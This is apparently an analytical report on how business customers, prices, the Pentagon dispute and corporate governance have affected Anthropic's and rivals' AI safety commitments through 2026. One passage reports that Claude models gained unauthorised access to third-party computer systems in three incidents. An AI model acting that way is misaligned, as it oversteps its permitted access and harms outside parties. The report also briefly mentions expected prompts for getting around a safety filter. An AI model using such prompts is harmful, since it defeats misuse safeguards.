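Some customers evidently wanted a description of the model and the sources of its training data before the law required developers to supply them. The sample questionnaire that Schwenger published in July 2024 already included requests for both, a year before the duty to inform downstream companies took effect. If a developer began supplying this information only after August 2025, the law is a more likely reason than customer demand.

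## What business customers reward and resist when they buy

A bank may ask about safety in its questionnaire and then buy whichever model writes the best code, so its payments are a useful check on whether it values safety as much as its questions suggest. The fullest public record of such payments is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026.

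### Anthropic's sales record

The Indian Express (2026), citing the filing, reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the twelve months to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them spent at least $1 million. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025.

The filing also gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total as they did then, counting those who left as zero. The rate doesn't show why spending grew. A software firm that gives Claude to ten times as many programmers raises the rate whether it trusts Anthropic's safety work or just likes the code Claude writes.

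Anthropic depends less on a few large customers than it did in 2025. Two customers each supplied 12% of its revenue that year, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). From January to September 2026, its five largest customers together supplied about 25%, and none supplied more than 10%. By the third quarter, customers outside the top five supplied 79% of revenue.

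*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts revenue in that quarter alone at $16.8 billion, which brings the total for the first nine months of the year to $33.1 billion. A customer that spends $1 million a year therefore supplies less than one thirty-thousandth of Anthropic's revenue and has little influence unless it acts together with other customers.

Amazon and Google have much more leverage over Anthropic. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September came through its cloud partners. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculated that in 2025 the two companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar they collected for Anthropic. They also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it.

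Most customers can show displeasure without cancelling anything, by sending their next requests to another provider. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of them have no long-term contract.

### How the prospectus connects safety with sales

The passages of the filing that reporters quoted present safety more as a commercial risk than as a selling point. Anthropic states that it must release increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models. The New Republic (2026) quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The race hypothesis predicts this, but the evidence is weak because companies fill the risk section of a prospectus with everything that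 might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company.

Anthropic estimates in the filing that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them. Breaking a commercial term need not endanger anyone, so only part of this revenue involved dangerous use. The estimate is a rough upper limit on the sales Anthropic would have lost if it had enforced its rules perfectly. Anthropic expects the share to fall as enforcement improves.

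### What surveys and payments measure

Several organisations collect data on how businesses use AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey with an index from Ramp, a business payments company. ITPro reports a poll by Zapier, which sells automation software.

| Source | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey survey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Whether respondents say their organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly nine in ten |
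| Ramp AI Index | More than 85,000 US businesses | Whether a business paid for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Zapier poll | 500 US executives, 2026 | Whether the business could function if its main AI supplier shut off the service | 47% could not |

None of these results shows why a company chose its supplier. Benaich warns against ranking the results, because they count different things in different populations. All three organisations sell services to companies that adopt AI, although Ramp at least observes real payments.

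The Zapier result suggests that many buyers have reason to worry about losing the service. This happened in summer 2026, when Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models and switched them off for everyone. The software executives whom ITPro interviewed advise buyers to ask suppliers about their cloud providers, their major customers and how much notice they give of model changes, which are all questions of product assurance.

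Anthropic overtook OpenAI among the businesses in Ramp's data within a year. In October 2025, 16.6% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. A year later, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), 44.8% paid Anthropic and OpenAI's share was still 40.6%.

Anthropic had the stronger reputation for safety and won, which fits the safety-pays hypothesis, but something else probably explains most of its rise, because it already had that reputation when only a sixth of these businesses were paying it. Its growth also slowed in the third quarter of 2026, largely because users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive, according to Mowshowitz. That is one commentator's interpretation, but it agrees with Kahn's view that performance explains Anthropic's success with businesses. A fair test would compare two equally capable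 models from developers with different safety records. Payment data rarely allow this, because a new model changes the comparison every few weeks.

Counts of business customers also don't show how concentrated spending is. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Those firms spent $9,568 per employee in September 2026. If only the other 99% consider safety when they buy, it has little effect on the developers' revenue.

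### Falling prices

Customers complained about their AI bills through much of 2026, and by late summer the bills had almost stopped growing. Ramp customers' spending on tokens jumped 42% in July, then rose only 1.5% across August and September, although they kept using more tokens. AI spending rose 1.65% from September to October, while the average price per million tokens fell 21% (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Those two figures would mean that companies got nearly 30% more tokens for about the same money.

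List prices fell too. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at its launch in June. By November its successor, Fable 5.2, cost $8 and $40. For Fable 5.1, released between them, Anthropic cut the charge for text the model had already processed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimated that typical work would cost 25% less as a result, and some work by AI agents up to 45% less. The company presented the release as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* judged price and retention the big win for customers, ahead of the model's new abilities.

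The price cuts may have cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue growth, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026). That source is an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article about the filing, so the figure still needs checking.

Ramp attributes the fall in prices to competition among the best models and to greater efficiency. Businesses that signed or saw large contracts have also told its economist that customers have the stronger bargaining position. This is hearsay from an unknown number of firms, but it matters for safety because, in the travel agency model, a provider with less bargaining power does less safety work.

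We don't know whether lower prices have had that effect on any real developer. These accounts connect the price cuts with revenue, not with safety budgets. Anthropic is not short of money, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter at 11%. But in the travel agency model, even a rich developer does less safety work if it can't charge for that work. Testing this would require comparing a developer's quarterly safety spending with its prices.

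### The data retention rule for Fable

Many of Anthropic's business customers had negotiated zero data retention, under which Anthropic analysed their prompts and the model's answers and then discarded them. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved users, and announced that it would keep everything sent to or from these models for 30 days. Forrester warned clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode their existing agreements, applied even when they used the models through another company's platform, and allowed no opt-out.

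The rule was meant to catch attackers who spread their work out. A hacker can break an attack into dozens of requests that each look harmless and send them from several accounts. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record will miss the pattern. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it needs stored records to connect such requests, and that the records also help it notice when someone has stolen a customer's login. The rule therefore served frontier safety and also gave customers some protection.

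Security specialists interviewed for Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* partly sided with Anthropic. One called logging a fundamental part of security, and another thought it basically impossible to build adequate safeguards without it. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" and never explained why that meant 30 days.

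Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and logged every time a staff member looked at it. Even so, in a report that Metz quotes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company admitted that the policy would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

Several large customers did more than complain:

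- Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 but kept other Claude models, according to press reports relayed by TokenKarma.
- Nvidia restricted Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects.
- Booz Allen, a consultancy, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software.
- Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed for an irrevocable promise of zero retention before it would offer Anthropic's latest model to its own customers.

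Customers' objections were mostly about legal duties. A firm that lets a new supplier store its clients' data has to tell those clients and rewrite contracts. Law firms and drug companies also work under rules about who may read privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers were not among the people allowed. Some customers supported Anthropic's rule, and Anthropic published endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Stripe later welcomed the replacement too, because it lets Stripe keep the logs in its own cloud account.

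Anthropic announced that replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and began rolling out an early version in late November.

| | June rule | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Anthropic | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| For how long | 30 days | 30 days |
| Who searches for attack patterns | Anthropic | Anthropic's software, in occasional 15-minute scans |
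| Who can read a suspicious conversation | Anthropic's reviewers | The customer's staff |
| What Anthropic learns from an alert | The content | That an alert occurred |

The new system keeps most of the detection but leaves the investigation to the customer. A bank has a strong reason to investigate an alert if a thief is using its login, but it has less reason to investigate, and some reason to keep quiet, if one of its own employees is using Fable to attack a stranger. Anthropic would know something had triggered an alert but couldn't read the conversation to find out what.

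Until the replacement was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention. It later said this covered their own internal business applications. Zero retention left no stored records of those customers' use that could reveal an attack spread over several days.

This dispute meets the test for customer pressure better than any other example so far, because customers documented their demands before Anthropic acted and Anthropic itself cites those demands as its reason for the change. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* relays an Anthropic executive's statement that the company spent hundreds of hours with customers on the alternative. More than 100 customers took part, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of a group that represents the security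 chiefs of large banks worked out who should hold the data and the encryption keys, and when a person may look at the data. The banks could dictate such terms together, though no single bank supplies enough revenue to do so alone.

Competition also played a part. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention offer in August, less than a month before Anthropic's change. The banks had been working with Anthropic for months by then, so OpenAI's offer did not start the redesign, but it must have given Anthropic more reason to move quickly. OpenAI is now testing a system that would hide customers' conversations from the company even while its model processes them. If customers come to expect that, developers may find misuse harder to detect.

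Customers in this case pushed to loosen a frontier safety measure, which fits the race hypothesis. But they did not object to monitoring itself, and they accepted automated scans once they controlled the records. Anthropic charges nothing for the new system, and customers pay only their cloud provider's storage fees, which Anthropic expects to be negligible. Customers got a feature they wanted and the developer paid to design it, which is consistent with buyers having the stronger bargaining position.

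Nobody has published a figure for the sales Anthropic lost because of the June rule. Mowshowitz mentions the rule among several reasons for slower growth in the third quarter. Some customers probably switched from Fable to Opus, because Anthropic did not apply the rule to the latest Opus model. At November prices, Opus tokens cost half as much as Fable tokens, so Anthropic would have lost only half the revenue from a customer who switched.

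Fable's other main safeguard may also have annoyed customers. This filter sends some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, including some harmless ones, to a weaker model. The analyst firm Forrester predicted that the first document that security teams shared about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts for getting around the filter. But it also advised clients to write explicit safety obligations into their contracts with any supplier that uses Fable. Neither the prediction nor the advice shows what customers did.

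### The Pentagon and two usage limits

A bank that dislikes a developer's rules can stop buying, but the US Department of Defense could do much more. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it that July, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. In September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses".

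Anthropic agreed to drop all of its restrictions except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to its own court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions, but argued that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He said the company could not "in good conscience" give the department unrestricted access.

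On 4 March 2026 the department notified Anthropic that the company was a supply chain risk, a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. Defence contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The department issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

A federal judge in California struck down one of them in August, ruling that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law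 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a developer can lose defence business for building a usage limit into its model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

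Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A company suing over its losses has a reason to stress them, but the figure is plausible because the ban covers contractors as well as the Pentagon. Other customers did not desert Anthropic, and the twelvefold rise in its large accounts came over a period that included the dispute. Some of those customers may have admired its stand, but the sales figures don't distinguish them from customers who wanted a good coding model.

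The dispute supports the idea that a powerful customer can weaken a developer's rules, because Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions under pressure from one. Its refusal to drop the last two is harder to explain commercially, because they protect people who might be watched or killed, and those people are not paying customers. A developer that cared only about profit would probably have given way. The refusal is better evidence that the people running a developer may care about safety for its own sake, a motive the economic models leave out.

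### Business orders after the summer's incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The systems belonged to third parties, so the following months are a test of whether customers punish a developer for harm to others.

The broad figures show no mass departure of customers from Anthropic. In September, 43.8% of businesses using Ramp paid Anthropic, slightly more than in August. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, and each of its five largest customers spent a record amount.

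One figure suggests the opposite. Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's tokens fell by 13% in September. But Anthropic released the cheaper Fable 5.1 on September 1, some customers were still avoiding Fable over data retention, and OpenAI had a strong new model. Any of these could explain the fall, and Ramp attributes the general slowdown mainly to lower prices.

Individual decisions can also be too small to show up in totals like these. A bank that cancelled a $10 million project because of the incidents would have reduced Anthropic's quarterly revenue by about 0.06%. Finding such a bank would require asking purchasing managers which projects they paused in August and why.

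## How developers' safety policies and company structures have changed

Changes to a developer's safety rules are easier to trace than customers' private decisions, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. Anthropic made the most important such change in February 2026, when it narrowed its promise to stop work on a model it could not make safe.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If its models were about to cross a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the policy required the company to pause training until the matching safeguards were ready.

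The promise had exceptions even then. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe. A footnote in the October 2024 version added a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

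Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, made its main commitment depend on the company's lead over rivals. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new wording, under which Anthropic delays a model as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

If Anthropic had a model that could help engineer a virus and needed another four months to finish the safeguards, the 2023 policy would have required it to wait. Under version 3.0, it would wait if it believed its nearest rival was a year behind, but it could continue if the rival was a month behind. Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, and the policy doesn't specify how large a "significant" lead must be. The commitment to wait is therefore weakest when the race is closest, which is also when teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take the fewest precautions.

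Defenders of the change argue that no company can keep such a promise alone. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, they say, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its influence over them. Gan's model partly supports this argument. In the model, one developer's restraint lowers the risk, but by much less than a common rule does.

Anthropic replaced the firm promise with two kinds of document. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap describes its planned safety work. Its Risk Reports assess the dangers of its models, the safeguards in use, and whether to continue developing and selling them. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that it publishes the Risk Reports every three to six months, shares them with its board, and has outside parties review them.

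Outsiders can learn more from a regular Risk Report than from a promise the company has never had to keep. But publishing a report doesn't require the company to delay a launch. Anthropic could report a serious danger, explain that its rivals are close behind, and continue without breaking the clause that Axios quotes.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that developers created the race themselves by stalling regulation. A law that bound every developer would address Anthropic's objection to stopping alone. Tegmark's criticism applies less to Anthropic than to some of its rivals, because Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, before the governor signed it.

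The revision is consistent with the race hypothesis, but it does not show that business customers caused the change, because "significant lead" refers to building AI, not winning contracts. Axios notes that the revision came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon but gives no evidence that one led to the other.

### Rivals in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI wrote a similar exception ten months earlier. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

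- It had to confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It had to announce the adjustment publicly.
- The adjustment could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Its own safeguards still had to be more protective.

OpenAI's exception required a rival to release something dangerous first, while Anthropic's can apply when a rival is merely close. OpenAI's conditions also give outsiders more to check, especially the requirement that the company announce an adjustment.

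The third condition is weaker than it looks. Once a careless rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little to the total risk, so OpenAI could loosen its safeguards and still meet the condition. Other developers could then cite OpenAI's release to justify loosening theirs. One careless company could thus lower the standard for everyone, even if each of the others stayed slightly more careful than the one before it.

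Google DeepMind used the same reasoning in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, arguing that one company's security measures protect society much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. That is true of model theft, because a thief who can't steal one company's model can try another's. But a bank's data is just as safe with a careful supplier even if other suppliers are careless, so developers can't use this argument to justify weakening product assurance.

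### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

A written policy restrains a company only if someone can make its managers follow it. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board that can replace the chief executive, but Anthropic has changed most of this arrangement.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that Delaware law allows to pursue a purpose besides profit. It states in its prospectus that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company also warns investors that this purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

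Public benefit corporation status protects directors who delay a launch at shareholders' expense, but does little to make them delay one. Delaware law requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects, but only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If an attacker used Claude to shut down a hospital, the hospital could not sue over this duty unless it owned enough Anthropic shares.

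Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five members with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It cannot stop a launch or dismiss the chief executive itself, but it can choose directors who will.

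While preparing to sell shares to the public, the founders added a source of voting power to rival the trust's. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found no special founders' share in the first. A later draft gave the seven co-founders one Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more shares to the public can't dilute that percentage.

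Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four can normally decide, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they can't reach a majority, the share follows the public shareholders' votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the founders would keep this control even if they gave away 98% of their shares.

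| Group | Formal power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Cannot manage the company |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, which normally decide the other three seats | Cannot replace the trust's directors alone |
| Other employees | Class E shares, with votes on a few protected matters | No general vote |
| Public shareholders | 49.9% of general votes | Cannot outvote united founders |
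| Amazon and Google, through their Class N shares | A financial stake | No general vote |

If the safety team wanted to hold a model back for three months and the chief executive wanted to release it, the board could order the delay. If the board refused, the trust could replace four directors with people who would vote for the delay. The founders could then object, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* calls the outcome of such a clash one of the murkier parts of the structure.

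The power to overrule the trust seems to have moved from investors to the founders and staff. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June, before the new share classes took effect, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The change makes it harder for outside investors to force Anthropic to hurry, but the trust gives the public much less protection if the founders and most employees want to hurry.

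The trustees' backgrounds matter too, because they have to recognise a dangerous decision before they can respond to it. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist who advises the US government on security. A fifth seat was empty in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

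The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Both should know how large organisations handle risk, but neither is known for technical work on AI safety, so they would rely heavily on what Anthropic's safety staff told them. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, according to the company's Transparency Hub.

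The founders' control can end. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that if fewer than three founders remain eligible for 90 consecutive days, the Class F share normally disappears after a further 450 days. KSL reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so investors would have to wait through several elections to change the company's direction.

Customers don't appear to have asked for these changes. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) traces the trust to the founders' belief that AI might soon become immensely powerful. The lawyers who wrote it had designed the trust for Anthropic, so they had reason to present it favourably, but the trust predates nearly all of the company's business revenue. Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by saying that the founders are the right stewards of its mission.

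### The share sale

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares first traded at $111.50 but had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon.

Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, and six companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft and Nvidia were among the six, even though both had restricted their staff's use of Anthropic's models that summer over the data retention rule.

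In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because a public benefit corporation can put its purpose ahead of their returns. Nothing about the sale suggests that this deterred many buyers. They may have trusted the safety commitments, or expected the company to make so much money that the commitments hardly mattered.

Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but the share price still affects the people in charge. Each founder holds roughly 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave about $4 billion. Employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, and most must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Anthropic chose trustees with no financial stake in its success, but the founders and employees, who have a large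 stake, can together overrule them.

Anthropic also faces pressure from its spending commitments. The Tech Portal reports that these total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn $67.8 billion in revenue over a year, slightly less than those payments alone.

Anthropic can afford to pause training for a while. Its cash and short-term investments of $131.8 billion at the end of September, the roughly $79.4 billion it expected to receive from the public sale and the $26 billion from the private one total about $237 billion, more than three times the next year's commitments. It could also keep selling existing models during a pause. But paying the remaining $826 billion of commitments depends on years of further growth, so a pause long enough for customers to leave would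 be much harder to afford.

On the day Anthropic went public, its CEO, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

Taken literally, Amodei's promise is stronger than version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it makes no exception for close rivals. It is also hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic declines to slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding Amodei's wording to the policy. Until it does, customers and trustees can hold the company only to the weaker text.

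### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees OpenAI's business, whereas Anthropic uses a trust. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, and the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require stronger safeguards and halt a release.

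That is a more direct power than Anthropic's trust has, since the committee doesn't first have to replace anyone. The committee's independence is less clear, because nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board at the time of the reorganisation. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat only on the foundation's board and could attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

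The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated terms with OpenAI before they let its reorganisation proceed. OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decided on safety and security. The attorneys general had legal power over the nonprofit's assets, and their use of that power explains the terms better than pressure from business customers does.

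Investors could weaken these structures. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, a critic interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change their agreement with it. According to a paper described by Fortune, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, but neither company has resolved the tension between its mission and its investors.

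### Business revenue and safety grades

If business customers make developers safer, the developers that depend on them most should have the best safety records. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index offers a rough measure. A panel of outside experts grades each developer on subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies:

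| Developer | Overall grade | Main source of revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Business customers |
| OpenAI | C+ | Consumer subscriptions |
| Google DeepMind | C | Google's advertising |
| Meta | D | Advertising |

None of the other four companies, xAI and three Chinese developers, scored above a D.

Anthropic's top grade fits the hypothesis that safety pays, but OpenAI got the same grade while relying mostly on consumers. Two of the eight companies got that grade, so a company picked at random would have had a one-in-four chance of having it. Anthropic's grade is therefore very weak evidence of a causal link.

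More grades from the same eight companies would do little to show whether business sales affect safety, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Anthropic's founders, for example, made safety a stated aim before the company had a product to sell. A reputation for safety could also attract cautious business customers, which would reverse cause and effect. Or a third factor, such as skilled management, might improve both sales and safety.

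Even the revenue side of the comparison is imprecise. According to Legal 500, Anthropic counts organisations that have spent more than $100,000 in the past year rather than tracking "enterprise" customers as a group. A small software firm with heavy usage and a bank with a negotiated contract could both qualify, even if only the bank has reviewed Anthropic's safeguards. The index is also limited because the institute campaigns for stricter regulation and the grades predate version 3.0.

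Following one developer over time removes some of these differences. While Anthropic's business revenue rose sharply in the first half of 2026, the company loosened its pause commitment and started publishing Risk Reports. Loosening the commitment fits the race hypothesis, while publishing the reports fits the safety-pays hypothesis a little better. But Anthropic's models also became far more capable in the same months, and new laws took effect, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone how much customers contributed to either change.

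### Outside audits in 2026

Developers accepted several new forms of outside scrutiny between late 2025 and autumn 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a justification for any material change to the framework.

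Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and describes it as its way of complying with SB 53 and other rules. It keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which were not among the capability thresholds that Anthropic listed for its voluntary policy in July 2026. Those thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The law therefore accounts for Anthropic's written commitment on cyberattacks in this case.

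SB 53 gives the state some power over a developer that ignores its own framework, but the fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. The law also lets each developer write its own framework and doesn't require an independent audit of it.

In principle, embedded evaluators go further because they can see models before release. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Amodei had proposed them as the first of three steps toward slowing frontier AI development, and that Anthropic had committed to this step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. Competition between the two companies may have strengthened safety governance here, since neither would want to be the one to refuse. But Amodei presented the step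 as a response to the speed of AI progress, and no public record shows that business customers asked for it first.

Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. The companies had a political reason to sign, because an accord with the president could make stricter rules less likely.

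Anthropic's safety and risk committee appears in a prospectus that the company filed four weeks after signing the accord. The accord may explain the committee if Anthropic set it up after 29 September. If the committee already existed, Anthropic had promised something it was already doing.

| Step | Documented motive | Known customer demand beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 and other legal duties | None |
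| Risk Reports with outside review | Replacement for the firm promise to pause | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Concern about the pace of AI progress | None |
| White House accord | Agreement with the US government | None |

None of the four steps meets the test for customer pressure. Customers may have made demands in private, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to hide them. When customers objected to its data retention rule, for example, it publicised how closely it had worked with them on a replacement. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic links its safety practices to international codes and industry pledges, and mentions business customers mainly in connection with login controls, activity logs and other security features.

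Anthropic makes similar demands of its own suppliers. Those that store its data or host its systems must undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certificates. These demands protect Anthropic, much as a bank's questions to Anthropic protect the bank.

### Who pays the auditors, and what they may publish

Several of the outside bodies that examine AI developers already have some of the independence that the Gujarat trial gave its auditors.

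The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded and test Anthropic's models. METR, a nonprofit that also tests them, has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. These bodies would lose no fees by publishing a harsh report, but they could lose access to the next model, which gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing a developer in public.

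Accounting firms and certification bodies are in a weaker position because the developer hires them. The developer will presumably also hire the external auditor under the White House accord, unless the companies agree on a shared fund. Embedded evaluators could be even closer to the company, since they would work beside its staff for months.

Anthropic doesn't make clear in its description of its Risk Reports who chooses or pays the outside reviewers, or whether they can publish a disagreement. The right to publish matters as much as who pays. Suppose a reviewer can tell only Anthropic that a model needs three more months of testing, and Anthropic releases it anyway. The board and the trust can still act on the warning, but a bank deciding whether to sign a contract won't hear of it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers might learn from a full report how to get around a safeguard,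 but the reviewer could publish the conclusion without those details.

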